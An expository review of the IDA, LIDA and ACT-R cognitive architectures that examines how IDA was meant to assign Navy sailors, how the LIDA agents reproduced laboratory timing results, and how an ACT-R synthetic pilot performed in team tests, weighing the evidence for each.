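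## IDA: a software agent for assigning US Navy sailors

Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis developed IDA to automate the work of the US Navy's detailers, the personnel officers who decide where sailors are posted after each tour of duty. Around 2000 the Navy employed about 280 full-time detailers. A Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Agent-Based simulation system*, reports that they assigned more than 100,000 sailors a year.

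One to four detailers look after each community of 500 to 2,500 sailors with similar jobs and pay grades. They have to fill the Navy's vacancies, follow some sixty policies and keep moving costs down, while giving sailors what they want where possible. If a sailor and a detailer can't agree, the detailer assigns a job anyway, which the Navy prefers to avoid.

The Navy calls this work "distribution", and the Memphis group designed IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent) to do it for one community, aircraft technicians. According to Franklin (2003), in *IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System*, the project aimed to automate the Navy's assignments and to model human cognition in the process. The Navy supported it for five years. The group had already built Virtual Mattie, a clerical agent that also worked by email, and was developing a "conscious" version of it alongside IDA. Bogner's dissertation,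 *Realizing "Consciousness" in Software Agents* (1999), describes the first implementation of Baars's global workspace theory and names the Office of Naval Research and the Navy's Personnel Research and Development Center as funders.

### Global workspace theory and codelets

In Baars's theory, a mind consists mostly of small, specialised processes that run unconsciously and exchange little information. This is enough for routine activity, but in a new or difficult situation, the processes that could help may not have the information they need. Baars proposes that they get it through a global workspace, which holds very little at a time. Processes with related information form coalitions, which compete for the workspace. The workspace then broadcasts the winning coalition's information to all the other processes, and any that can use it respond.

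Suppose someone is driving home along a familiar road, hardly aware of steering, when the engine makes a strange noise. The driver becomes conscious of the noise and can then use it to recall an earlier breakdown, decide to slow down and think of a nearby garage, although separate processes handle each of these tasks.

*The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (Franklin, Baars and colleagues, 2005) cites dozens of brain-imaging studies in which conscious processing activated widespread areas of the brain and unconscious processing did not. The theory predicts this pattern. But the finding concerns how far activity spreads, and it is weaker evidence that this activity recruits other processes to solve a problem.

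IDA's equivalents of the specialised processes are codelets, small pieces of code that typically run independently of one another. Each looks for one condition and does one job:

| Type of codelet | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perceptual | Recognises a particular kind of text in an email |
| Information | Carries data that describe a situation |
| Attention | Looks for one kind of situation that may need a broadcast |
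| Behaviour | Carries out part of an action |
| Expectation | Checks whether an action had the expected result |

When an attention codelet finds the situation it looks for in working memory, it forms a coalition with the information codelets that describe that situation. Coalitions then compete, and a codelet's activation measures its strength in this competition, whereas activation in ACT-R measures the availability of a memory. IDA broadcasts the contents of the winning coalition to every codelet, and the relevant behaviour codelets respond by preparing possible actions.

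IDA chooses between these actions with a behaviour net, based on a design by the computer scientist Pattie Maes. Each behaviour resembles a production rule, with preconditions and effects. It receives activation from the current situation, from IDA's built-in drives and from behaviours linked to it. IDA carries out the behaviour with the most activation if its preconditions hold and its activation is above a threshold. The whole round then repeats. The group later developed this round into LIDA's timed cognitive cycle.

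Soar has to choose a single option only when it selects an operator, but IDA also has to choose earlier, because only one coalition at a time can reach all the codelets.

### From an email to an offer

Franklin's 2003 article describes a sailor near the end of a tour who asks IDA for a suitable assignment around San Diego. In *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work*, Franklin explains how IDA handles such a request.

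A first message usually contains the sailor's name, social security number and pay grade, and perhaps a preference. IDA's perceptual codelets look for telltale pieces of text, without analysing the grammar, and match the message to one of a few dozen types, in this case a request for a job. IDA then puts the message type and the sailor's details into working memory.

In *Perceptual Memory and Learning*, Franklin argues that this counts as understanding, and compares IDA to a clerk who can send out a notice of a mathematics seminar without knowing the mathematics. The comparison is reasonable for the kinds of request the designers anticipated, but a clerk could also deal with an email that fitted none of the usual types.

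IDA next retrieves the sailor's personnel record and searches the Navy's list of vacancies, discarding jobs that fail a strict requirement. It scores each remaining job with a weighted sum:

F = Σ_i w_i f_i

Here f_i measures how well the job suits the sailor and the Navy on issue *i*, such as moving costs or the policy that sea duty should follow shore duty, and w_i is the importance of that issue. If the only issues were cost, with a weight of 0.6, and location, with a weight of 0.4, a San Diego job that scored 0.5 on cost and 1 on location would have a fitness of 0.70. A job elsewhere with a cheaper move, scoring 0.9 on cost and 0.2 on location, would have a fitness of 0.62. IDA works out the score for each issue in a separate round of attention, broadcast and action.

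Detailers' decisions are partly subjective, so the right weights are hard to determine. In *Learning High Quality Decisions with Neural Networks in "Conscious" Software Agents*, Kelemen, Franklin and Liang tried several statistical methods for learning to make good assignments and reported that two of them classified decisions very accurately. This learning was an addition to the original design. The group had built nearly all of the running program by hand, and Franklin says it had "essentially no learning".

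IDA then checks the dates, starting with the job with the highest fitness. It picks a date for the sailor to depart the current post, adds time for leave, travel and any training, and calculates when the sailor would arrive. If the new post is open to arrivals from June to August and the sailor would arrive in October, the gap is two months. When the gap is too large, IDA tries another departure date, and after several failures it may drop the job.

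IDA chooses among the jobs that pass using an idea from the nineteenth-century psychologist William James, who held that people act on a thought of an action as soon as it comes to mind, unless another thought opposes it. Several attention codelets can propose jobs, each weighting cost, fitness, the gap and the Navy's priorities differently. When a proposal wins the competition for broadcast, a timekeeper codelet starts a countdown. If no other codelet objects or proposes a different job before time runs out, IDA marks the job as one to offer.

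Two codelets could in principle alternate between the same two proposals forever. To prevent this, a codelet loses some activation each time it repeats a proposal, which makes it less likely to win again. The timekeeper also shortens the countdown as the process goes on.

IDA then emails the sailor its offer and handles each reply in much the same way. The sailor in Franklin's example asks for a job at the El Toro Marine base instead, and IDA refuses because the sailor is due for sea duty. The sailor then asks to wait two weeks for the next list of vacancies, and IDA agrees. After about a dozen emails, the sailor accepts a post on a ship that sails from San Diego.

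### Tests with detailers

Franklin's article presents this as a real exchange between IDA and a sailor, but the longer paper says IDA had no online dealings with sailors who were actually seeking a new post. Human detailers played the sailors in the tests. According to Franklin, they typically nodded as they watched IDA work and said, "Yes, that's how I do it." He also reports that the tests satisfied the Navy. Two years later, Franklin, Baars and colleagues wrote that IDA "has matched the performance of the Navy's human detailers".

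The detailers were well qualified to notice a bad assignment, so their approval is some evidence that IDA's assignments were good. But these statements do not include the number of test cases, an error rate or a comparison of IDA's choices with those of detailers given the same sailors and vacancies. Detailers also know Navy policy and what a proper request looks like, so real sailors would probably have written less predictable emails. This matters because IDA relied on recognising a few dozen types of message.

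The tests therefore support the claim that IDA could carry out most of a detailer's work in a demonstration. They are weak evidence that it worked as well as a detailer, and weaker evidence still that it thought like one. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not predict numerical data from experiments.

The survey *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (2023) looked for agents that combined a broad set of cognitive abilities with the ability to work through the same channels as a human user. Of eleven systems, only IDA met all the criteria. The survey based this assessment on what IDA's designers had published about the system. It also suggests that IDA met the channel criterion mainly because email was the only practical option at the time.

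### Whether IDA entered service

In *Perceptual Memory and Learning*, Franklin writes that IDA "completely automates the work of Navy personnel agents (detailers)" and "does personnel work for the US Navy". A reader could easily conclude that the Navy was using IDA. The paper on the Navy work describes IDA more cautiously, as able to do everything a detailer did except write the final orders. The group also said that IDA was a prototype and that they were redesigning it as a system of about 350,000 agents.

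The original plan was to add the missing feature and deploy a separate version of IDA for each community. Two years into the project, the Navy asked instead for an individual agent for every sailor and every command, the Navy's term for a unit such as a ship or base. A sailor would discuss preferences with their own agent in a private chat room. That agent would negotiate with the agents of various commands, and a broker agent would check any agreement against Navy policy.

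Franklin conceded that a single system with hundreds of thousands of such sophisticated agents was impossible. The group planned to build a separate system for each community of 500 to 5,000 sailors. By 2003, after a year's work on the new design, the group had something it could demonstrate. IDA itself was complete only in the sense that the group could now use its technology in the larger project.

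In June 2005, people were still assigning sailors to jobs. *Technology Review of Multi-Agent Systems and Tools* (Fang, Reed and colleagues, 2005), a report for the Navy's personnel research office, describes about 300 detailers handling more than 325,000 sailors. Sailors complained of favouritism, commands had little influence over whom they received, and detailers spent many hours correcting faulty records. The report proposes an online marketplace in which software agents would represent sailors and commands, much like the redesigned IDA. It evaluates six systems for building these agents, but not IDA. This suggests that the Navy was not simply continuing with the Memphis software, though it doesn't mean that the Navy had judged IDA a failure, because the six systems were general-purpose tools. Later that year, *Computational efficiencies for multi-agents* (Liebowitz and Simien, 2005) described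 the personnel research office as developing a system of this kind itself.

More than twenty years later, the Navy is testing AI on the same problem. DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management* quotes Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary responsible for Navy personnel, who said of enlisted sailors in April 2026, "Up to this point, we're manually trying to place them." In the new pilot, an AI system emails sailors ten suggested jobs, which they are free to ignore. A couple of thousand people had taken part by the time Kohlmann spoke. As he described it, the system makes suggestions and leaves the rest of the process to an app and to people, whereas its designers wanted IDA to negotiate and settle the assignment.

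Kohlmann was promoting a new project and did not mention IDA, so we can't tell from the remark what happened to the Memphis software. "Manually" is also an oversimplification. By 2005 the Navy already had a computer system for advertising jobs to sailors, and CNA's *Navy Enlisted Detailing Marketplace Assignment Algorithm* (2022) describes sailors applying for openings from a prioritised list in each assignment cycle. But the remark would be very odd if a program had ever taken over the detailers' work. Taken with Franklin's own account and the 2005 report, it suggests that IDA very likely never entered service. The immediate reason seems to have been the Navy's change of plan, since Franklin reports no failed trial.

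### What "conscious" meant

The Memphis group called IDA a "conscious" software agent, usually in quotation marks. Franklin explains in a footnote that the marks limit the claim to functional consciousness. This means doing what consciousness does in Baars's theory, which is to select some information and make it available throughout the system. Subjective, or phenomenal, consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain. A programmer could tell from the code whether IDA had the broadcasting mechanism, but not whether it experienced anything.

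It is less clear that the assignment task needed functional consciousness. A conventional program could search the same databases, compute the same weighted sums and check the same dates without any broadcast. The tests with detailers did not compare IDA with such a program, so they could not show that the broadcast helped. In Baars's theory, consciousness is also most useful for new problems, whereas IDA dealt with what Franklin calls "routine problems with novel content". The sailor and the vacancies changed, but the steps were familiar. As of 2003, the group had designed the ability to solve novel problems but had not yet implemented it.

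Franklin also proposed that in humans the broadcast corresponds to phenomenal consciousness, which raises the question of why the same mechanism would not produce experience in a machine. In *"Conscious" Software Agents*, a summary of a talk, Franklin leaves this question open. He writes that IDA has the mechanisms the theory requires but no self, although the group believed it could add one. He suggests that IDA could be made to report its "experiences", and asks how anyone would support or deny the claim that it was truly conscious.

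IDA's reports of its own experience wouldn't help much in determining whether it is conscious. Researchers rely on what people say to find out what those people are conscious of, but if programmers had written IDA's reports, IDA would produce them whether or not it experienced anything.

The disagreement depends largely on functionalism, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as the view that minds are defined by their functional organisation. If this is true of experience, a computer with the right organisation could be conscious. *Franklin quotes* (2009), a handout for a University at Buffalo course on consciousness, quotes Franklin and his co-authors asking why consciousness should not extend to artificial systems that process information as mammals do. The handout objects that this assumes functionalism. It cites the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who linked experience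 to a particular kind of brain tissue, the dense tangle of fibres and connections between nerve cell bodies. On that view, copying the broadcast in software would not be enough to produce experience.

Franklin expected the argument to lose its practical importance. In another passage in the handout, from 2003, he predicts that software agents and robots will become so capable and communicative that people will simply assume they are conscious. He may be right about what people will assume, but their assumption could still be wrong.

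## LIDA: a general model of mind tested on laboratory tasks

Programmers had written nearly all the knowledge IDA used to assign sailors. Franklin's group wanted its next system to acquire knowledge for itself, so it added learning to IDA's design and called the result LIDA. The D first stood for "Distribution", as in IDA, but the group later changed it to "Decision", which suits a model no longer tied to the Navy's task.

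Franklin's ambitions also grew, and in 2007 he described LIDA as an attempt at a cognitive "theory of everything", with parts for perception, several kinds of memory, attention, learning, deliberation and problem solving. LIDA was tested against human data on a much smaller scale, mainly with four programs that press buttons in simulated psychology experiments.

### One cognitive cycle

LIDA's central hypothesis is that all human thinking consists of short cycles of sensing, interpreting and acting. Madl, Baars and Franklin call these cycles "cognitive atoms" in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (2011). Pressing a button when a light comes on takes one cycle, while planning a journey takes many.

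Suppose someone is driving along a familiar route and has to turn left at a particular street. A cycle has three phases:

1. **Understanding.** Feature detectors respond to the shapes on a street sign and activate nodes in perceptual memory, which represent things the driver can recognise. The recognised items enter a workspace, LIDA's working memory, and bring back related memories, such as a wrong turn last week. Codelets then link these pieces into a model of the current situation.
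2. **Attention.** The situation also includes a cyclist and a song on the radio, which is more than the driver can deal with at once. As in IDA, attention codelets form coalitions that compete for the broadcast. Here the sign wins.
3. **Action and learning.** The broadcast reaches procedural memory, which stores schemes. Each scheme has a context, an action, an expected result and a number for how reliably the action has produced that result. Schemes that fit the broadcast become candidates, and the agent selects one and carries it out. Meanwhile, its memories learn from the same broadcast.

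On this account, the driver is conscious of the sign but not of choosing to turn, because the choice happens unconsciously after the broadcast. Conscious deliberation takes many cycles, in which proposals and objections are broadcast one after another, as when IDA chose which job to offer.

Madl and colleagues estimated the length of each phase from other researchers' brain experiments. They put recognition at 80 to 100 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, partly because magnetic pulses to the visual system disrupt sight most in that window and have little effect afterwards. They put the start of the broadcast at 200 to 280 milliseconds, mainly from studies that compared brain activity when people noticed a stimulus with activity when they missed it.

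Choosing an action then takes another 60 to 110 milliseconds. In the experiment behind the lower figure, people responded after 279 milliseconds on average, and the brain activity that Madl and colleagues associate with the broadcast began at about 200. Of the remaining 79 milliseconds, the signal takes about 20 to travel from the brain to the hand, which leaves about 60 for the choice. A whole cycle therefore takes between 260 (200 + 60) and 390 (280 + 110) milliseconds.

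Cycles can overlap, so one can still be selecting an action while the next takes in new information, but only one broadcast can happen at a time. The group links each broadcast to a brain rhythm of four to seven waves a second, which would put conscious moments at least 140 to 250 milliseconds apart. LIDA's cycle is several times longer than the 50 milliseconds ACT-R allows for one rule, partly because it includes recalling memories and interpreting the situation.

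Madl and colleagues call their figures working estimates and note that they come from very simple tasks, most of which required no recall. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues (2022) give a wider range of 200 to 500 milliseconds, so a reaction time that falls within it is weaker evidence for the model.

### Learning from every broadcast

A LIDA agent is supposed to learn only from what it broadcasts, and to learn something from every broadcast. If the street sign shows an unfamiliar name, perceptual memory gains a node for it. A separate memory keeps a record of the event for a few hours or a day. If the left turn works, the scheme for turning there becomes stronger. The agent stores new items with very little justification and lets them decay unless something reinforces them.

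Feelings affect learning and action in LIDA. IDA had built-in drives, but LIDA's designers replaced them with nodes for feelings such as thirst. An active thirst node helps a coalition that contains it win the competition, and then favours schemes for getting a drink. Stronger feelings also produce stronger learning, until they become so strong that they interfere with it.

To support the link between attention and learning, the group cites an experiment in which people looked at thousands of pictures for about five seconds each and later recognised most of them, without having tried to memorise them. This is good evidence that attention can be enough for learning, but it doesn't show that attention is necessary. The group accepts that people seem to learn a little from stimuli they never consciously notice. These effects are small, but there is no obvious way to explain them with a model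 in which learning happens only through broadcasts.

### The conceptual model and the software

Much of LIDA exists only as a description. By 2014 the group's papers used different subscripts for the conceptual model and the part that ran on a computer, so that readers could tell which one a claim was about. In a 2016 tutorial, Franklin, Madl and colleagues admit that even the conceptual model is "hard to 'wrap one's head around'". Describing the model had by then taken over a decade and some seventy-five papers.

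The group first released the software, a general framework written in Java, in about 2011. It includes default versions of most modules. A developer lists the agent's nodes, schemes and timings in a configuration file and writes new code mainly for the parts that sense the environment and act on it.

Madl and colleagues described this framework as "almost completely implemented", which was roughly true of the modules needed for one simple cycle. By 2014 the group was saying it had implemented and tested only a small subset of the model. Most of the model's learning mechanisms were missing. An earlier program had learned new procedures, but nobody had moved that ability into the new framework. Episodic learning worked in software but had not been compared with human data, and perceptual learning was still in development. The account of emotion was entirely conceptual.

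### Reacting to a light

The group built its four agents partly to look for a single set of internal parameters that would reproduce many experiments without readjustment. Madl and colleagues say that failure to find one should be a warning that the model needs revision. Meeting this demanding standard would answer part of Roberts and Pashler's criticism of good fits as evidence for a theory.

The first agent watches a light that can be red or green and presses a button when the light turns green. Over 30 trials, the agent took 283 milliseconds on average. People typically respond in 190 to 220 milliseconds. Madl and colleagues subtract the time the signal takes to reach the hand and compare the agent with a human cycle of 200 milliseconds, which makes the agent about 40% slower.

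This was more a calibration than a test. The developers set the attention codelets to run every 200 milliseconds because they believed that conscious processing begins at about that time, and they set action selection to run every 110 milliseconds, the top of their estimated range. With these settings, the agent was bound to respond within a few hundred milliseconds. Madl and colleagues say that the agent's main purpose was to adjust such parameters.

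They attribute the remaining gap to anticipation, since people prepare to press the button before the light changes and the agent can't. This is plausible, but the group also estimates that people in simple tasks often respond at about the time the broadcast begins. If anticipation doesn't fully explain this, people may sometimes respond without waiting for a broadcast.

### Seeing lines move

The second agent repeats an experiment in which the psychologist Alan Allport tested whether consciousness comes in separate moments. People watched a horizontal line jump upwards through 12 positions, then saw a blank screen for as long as the climb had taken. They adjusted the speed until they saw all the lines flickering together, with no movement.

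J. M. Stroud had proposed that conscious moments are distinct, do not overlap and contain no information about order. If so, movement should disappear at two speeds. At the faster one, the lines and the blank period fit into a single moment. At the slower one, which takes twice as long, the lines fill one moment and the blank period fills the next. People who started slow and sped up should therefore stop at a cycle about twice as long as people who started fast and slowed down. Allport found no such difference, either in this version or in one where the lines filled the screen and there was no blank period:

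| Display cycle with no visible movement | Speeding up | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| People, half screen | 95.5 ms | 81.4 ms |
| LIDA agent, half screen | 96 ms | 96 ms |
| People, full screen | 86.2 ms | 70.7 ms |
| LIDA agent, full screen | 84 ms | 84 ms |

Conscious moments in LIDA are also discrete, which seemed to conflict with Allport's result. The agent avoids the conflict because a moment can contain items from earlier ones, especially items it is attending to. Madl and colleagues compare this to an old television screen, where each new image appears before the last has fully faded.

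The agent matches the human averages very closely when the display speeds up, and reproduces the drop from half screen to full screen. When the display slows down, its result is about 14 milliseconds too high in both versions. Madl and colleagues treat the difference between the two human columns as statistically insignificant, so this mismatch may not be evidence against the model.

The developers wrote the agent's twelve perceptual nodes and two schemes by hand. A controller changed the speed of the display, and the agent only reported whether it saw movement. The result shows that discrete moments are compatible with Allport's data if their contents can overlap. But a theory of continuous consciousness also predicts a single threshold, so the experiment isn't evidence for LIDA over that theory. Allowing overlap also removes the prediction that made Stroud's version easy to test.

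### Two tests of attention

The third agent faces a screen with a white square on each side. A coloured cue replaces one square for 200 milliseconds, and shortly afterwards a small black target appears in one of the two squares. People and the agent both responded in about 360 milliseconds when the target appeared on the cued side and about 380 when it appeared on the other side.

According to the group, when the target appears on the cued side, the cue has already prepared the right scheme and the agent only has to select it. When the target appears on the other side, preparing a new scheme takes another 20 milliseconds, which accounts for the whole effect. The match with the human data supports the model only if the developers had a reason other than those data to choose 20 milliseconds.

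In *A LIDA-based Model of the Attentional Blink*, Madl and Franklin address a harder phenomenon. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of pictures, they often miss the second if it comes 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, but usually see it if it comes immediately after. The fourth agent saw a new picture every 107 milliseconds and had to report two vehicles among pictures of faces.

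In this agent, the strength of a coalition depends on how much its pictures stand out, how well they match what the codelet is looking for, how useful that codelet has been, some random noise, and a general boost to attention. The first target makes the boost rise and then fall below its normal level. What happens next depends on when the second target appears:

- **After 107 milliseconds**, it joins the first target's coalition while the boost is still high, and the agent reports both.
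- **After 213 milliseconds**, it arrives during the dip. A coalition of faces that formed while the boost was high can then win, and the agent misses the vehicle.
- **After 427 milliseconds**, the boost has recovered, and the agent usually reports the second target.

The agent reproduced this basic pattern with the same parameters as the earlier agents, which is some progress towards a single set. However, the developers had to add the boost. They took its shape from recordings of a monkey's locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem that releases noradrenaline. This is better than drawing a curve to fit the human results. But other researchers had already proposed that these cells cause the blink, so much of the agent's success may come from that theory rather than from LIDA. The developers also wrote the task instructions by hand, as one codelet that looked for vehicles, another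 that looked for distractors, and schemes for pressing the buttons.

Madl and Franklin list eight findings about the attentional blink and explain all of them in terms of the model, but they simulated only the basic effect. Some explanations follow naturally from the model. For example, people often confuse the order of two adjacent targets, and a LIDA coalition holds no information about order. Others require an addition to the model. People who have to report every picture show no comparable blink, and Madl and Franklin explain this by giving the agent a different codelet for that task. They say that further simulations would have to verify such explanations.

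The four agents together show that LIDA's cycle can run and produce human-like timing in tasks that last less than a second. They share some parameters, which makes them more convincing than four unrelated models would be. But they don't test the claim that longer thinking is built from these cycles, because none of the tasks requires longer thinking.

### The group's own list of weaknesses

In 2014 the group named five main shortcomings. The software had no deliberation, reasoning or other process that takes several cycles, and the group acknowledged that such processes were the great strength of Soar and ACT-R. LIDA also had no model of language, very little on causes and probabilities, and no working metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. The software was at an early stage and was supported by far less human data than ACT-R had accumulated over some thirty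 years.

LIDA was a broader theory than IDA, but its software could do less in two respects. It lacked deliberation, which IDA had. IDA also had a form of metacognition, although its designers had attached that as a separate architecture.

### A foundation for general intelligence

Franklin in 2007, and Usef Faghihi and Franklin in 2012, nevertheless proposed LIDA as a foundation for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that every autonomous agent, whether a person, an animal or a robot, has to keep sensing its surroundings, interpreting them and deciding what to do next. If one cycle describes all of these agents, a designer could start from it and add what a particular agent needs.

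The second part of the case is about complexity. A capable agent in the real world receives far more information than it can use, so it needs attention to select what matters. Its designers can't write down everything it will need to know, so it has to learn in several ways at once and without a teacher labelling its experience. LIDA's design includes each of these abilities. The group also thought LIDA's wide coverage would give AGI researchers a common vocabulary for comparing their systems, and claimed that it helped address six of nine open problems in a well-known review of cognitive architectures.

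These are good reasons to want an architecture with LIDA's parts, but weaker reasons to think that LIDA's versions of them would work, because adding an ability to a diagram is much easier than writing a program that has it. For instance, the group argued that running many processes in parallel is vital for handling complex perception, but conceded that its agents were too simple to test this.

### Grounded cognition and the brain

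The group also justified LIDA by its agreement with psychology and neuroscience. It adopted the theory of grounded cognition, which holds that concepts are built from perception and action. On this view, thinking of a dog partly re-creates the experience of seeing or hearing one. The group therefore rejected "amodal" symbols, which are not tied to any particular sense, and wanted every node to trace back to the agent's sensors.

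The laboratory agents have little of this grounding. The first agent reads the colour of a light directly from the program that simulates the environment, rather than processing an image. In a 2023 dissertation from Franklin's group, Kugele raises the more basic objection that theories using only perceptual representations struggle to explain abstract concepts and rarely come with well-specified computer models. Kugele's version of LIDA therefore combines perceptual representations with amodal ones. This modifies a principle that the group had earlier listed among LIDA's main advantages over other architectures.

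LIDA is linked to the brain more loosely than ACT-R, which researchers have tested with brain scans. Franklin's group proposed likely counterparts for LIDA's modules, such as the hippocampus for recent events and the basal ganglia for selecting actions, but called the mapping tentative and said that LIDA was not meant to model brains. A module may correspond to many regions, and the regions may differ from one cycle to the next. This avoids the objections to pairing each ACT-R module with one region, but makes the mapping very hard to refute. Neuroscience constrains LIDA more firmly through the timings, for which the group gave specific numbers.

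### The 2013 exchange

In *Conceptual Commitments of the LIDA Model of Cognition*, Franklin, Strain and colleagues (2014) argue that work on whole minds "cannot await theoretical convergence" in the study of perception, memory, learning and other parts of cognition. Psychology, neuroscience and AI offer different and sometimes conflicting views, so a model-builder has to adopt tentative hypotheses that connect them. Franklin and colleagues call these hypotheses "conceptual commitments" and ask AGI researchers which ones are essential.

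The article appeared in the 2013 volume of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, but the journal did not publish it online until April 2014. *Conceptual Commitments of AGI Systems* (Dindo, Marshall and colleagues, 2014) collects six commentaries and a reply from Steve Strain and Franklin. Laird set out Soar's own commitments. Benjamin Angerer and Stefan Schneider wrote about the general problems of unified theories, and Antonio Chella about LIDA's commitment to consciousness. Travis Wiltshire and colleagues asked whether LIDA agents could interact socially.

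In *The Radical Interactionism Conceptual Commitment*, Georgeon and Aha accept that perception and action form an indivisible cycle, but think LIDA should take the idea further. LIDA still treats observations and actions as separate things that the cycle joins, whereas Georgeon and Aha would make the interaction itself the basic unit. A robot, for example, would begin with experiences such as pushing and meeting resistance, and infer from regularities among them that there is a wall. This challenges LIDA, whose cycle begins with sensory input that already represents something in the world.

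Franklin's answer to the problem of disagreement is a sensible research strategy, because nobody can build a complete agent without making such choices. But LIDA's breadth rests on many assumptions, any of which could be wrong, and the four agents tested only a few of them. To learn which of two lists of commitments is right, researchers would have to give the same tasks to agents built on each, not just compare the lists.

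### Later work, and the project after Franklin

The group later extended LIDA in many directions. *Papers*, the group's publication list, includes a series from 2013 to 2018 on spatial memory, which Tamas Madl and others developed both for robots and as a model of how brains represent places. Strain, Kugele and Franklin worked on medical diagnosis with a system called Medical Agent X. In 2018 Nisrine Ait Khayi and Franklin began work on language with an agent that learns the meaning of vervet monkeys' alarm calls, which warn of different predators. This also addressed the lack of perceptual learning, though learning a few calls is much simpler than learning to understand sentences.

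Other work remained closer to philosophy. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) used LIDA to describe how an agent might work through an ethical problem, with emotions as part of the process. In 2020 the group published a theoretical framework for giving LIDA a self, which Franklin had said IDA lacked. A 2023 paper discussed how a bodily self might interact with the story a person tells about their own life.

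Franklin died in January 2023. Kugele completed the dissertation on grounded cognition that May, and Daqi Dong published two papers that year on agents that describe their own conscious contents, an idea Franklin had once suggested for IDA. As of March 2026, the group's list had no publications after 2023. Outside the group, Teodor Ukov and colleagues published a system in 2025 for measuring people's cognitive cycle during a continuous reaction-time task, and they cited earlier work by Franklin and Baars.

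## ACT-R as a simulated teammate and a robot controller

Far more human data supports ACT-R than LIDA, but most ACT-R models, like LIDA's, perform a single laboratory task. The model of children's algebra, for example, only solves equations. From around 2000, researchers working for the US military tried to build larger agents with ACT-R, including a pilot for a simulated drone and controllers for robots. Such an agent has to keep working for half an hour or more among people who do unexpected things, and its designers can't pick a task that suits the theory.

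### A pilot that reads messages

The Air Force Research Laboratory's synthetic teammate is an ACT-R agent that acts as the pilot in a team of three. The team flies a simulated reconnaissance drone and tries to photograph 11 or 12 targets in a 40-minute mission. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot about each waypoint. The photographer negotiates altitude and speed with the pilot, then reports whether the picture is good. They communicate only by text.

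The laboratory wanted agents that could stand in for people in training exercises. Ball, Heiberg and Silber, who worked on the agent's language, argued that training would suffer unless the agent closely matched human behaviour, including language. This is why the agent was based on a theory of human cognition, although an ordinary program might have been able to fly the drone.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes four components, all built in ACT-R. The navigator might write that the next waypoint is TKE, that it is a target, and that airspeed there must stay between 50 and 200.

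- **Language comprehension** works out what the message means. It uses a linguistic theory called Double-R, which, according to Franz's *Synthetic Teammate*, concerns how grammar encodes what a phrase refers to and how those things are related.
- **The situation component** represents the current state of the mission. It gives the other components the context they need, and they update it in return.
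- **Task behaviour** flies the drone by reading the instruments on the screen, clicking and typing.
- **Language generation and dialogue management** produces the pilot's own messages.

The agent has about 2,400 production rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It correctly identified 95% of parts of speech in a sample of raw text. The best systems of the time reached 97%, but on text already divided into words.

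### The comparison with human pilots

Cooke and colleagues tested the agent with students at Arizona State University. Thirty teams flew five missions each. Some had the synthetic pilot, ten had a novice human pilot, and in the rest an experimenter acted as pilot, following a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment.

| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
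|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Cooke and colleagues concluded that teams with the agent performed about as well as teams of novices. This is a fair reading of the overall team scores, though the 44-point difference could easily be chance, and a study with so few teams could have missed a real difference. The agent was clearly a worse pilot than the novices. Its score also fell over the first four missions while theirs rose, which is awkward for ACT-R because the architecture is best known for explaining how people improve with practice.

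In 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, the agent had averaged 889, better than the human experts in the later experiment. It seems to have flown much more reliably with predictable partners than with people. In four missions it stopped interacting with its partners, even though they were sending clear and timely messages. The researchers replaced the scores from those missions with statistical estimates, so the averages in the table don't fully reflect the failures.

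The human partners also had to adapt to the agent. They received sample messages to follow, with advice to use full sentences, put everything about a waypoint into one message and avoid misspellings. They were also warned that the pilot probably wouldn't recognise "haere" as the waypoint H-area. Cooke and colleagues say they did this to get round comprehension problems and study teamwork instead. That was sensible for their purposes, but the experiment is not evidence that the agent could handle ordinary chat.

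Good teams in this task send information before anyone asks for it. Teams with the agent sent fewer status updates than the others and repeated their requests more often. People's expectations may explain some of this. In an earlier experiment, the researchers told half the teams that their human pilot was a program, and those teams gave the pilot more suggestions.

Only the teams with the scripted expert as pilot improved over the missions. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to the pilot repeatedly prompting teammates for the right information. If they are right, a good training partner may need good communication habits more than human memory or reaction times.

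### Giving ACT-R a body

In standard ACT-R, the world is a computer screen. The model locates objects by their screen coordinates, and its hands can operate only a keyboard, mouse or joystick. *ACT-R/E*, by Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, describes how a group at the US Naval Research Laboratory adapted the architecture for robots (the E stands for "embodied").

ACT-R/E adds two spatial modules to ACT-R. One represents landmarks and the robot's position among them, and the other represents the shape, position and orientation of objects close enough to grasp. ACT-R/E also changes the visual module to account for the robot's own movements and gives the motor module a model of the robot's body. Separate vision software still recognises the objects, and ACT-R/E determines only what the robot does with that information.

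One of the group's models learns to follow another person's gaze, which infants begin to do reliably at about 11 months. It works as follows:

1. At first the model strongly favours a rule that picks an object at random, looks at it and then looks back at the caregiver. If the caregiver was looking at the same object, the model receives a small reward.
2. The model also has a gaze-following rule with a much lower utility. Because utilities are noisy, this rule occasionally wins.
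3. When it does, the model uses the module for nearby objects to find which way the caregiver's head is facing. It searches along that line and looks at the first object it finds.
4. This earns a reward more often than guessing. With two toys in the room, a random choice is right only half the time. The utility of following the caregiver's gaze therefore rises, until that rule usually wins.

Trafton and colleagues compared the model with an experiment by Valerie Corkum and Chris Moore on infants in three age groups. Before training, only the 10- to 11-month-olds reliably looked where the experimenter was looking. After training, in which a toy lit up whenever the experimenter looked at it, the 8- to 9-month-olds did so too. The model's results were within the margin of error for all three age groups, before and after training.

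Trafton and colleagues conclude from this that gaze following is learned and not solely inborn. But the model had the gaze-following rule from the start and learned only to prefer it. It explains how an infant might come to use an ability more often, but not where the ability comes from. The match also rests on only six percentages.

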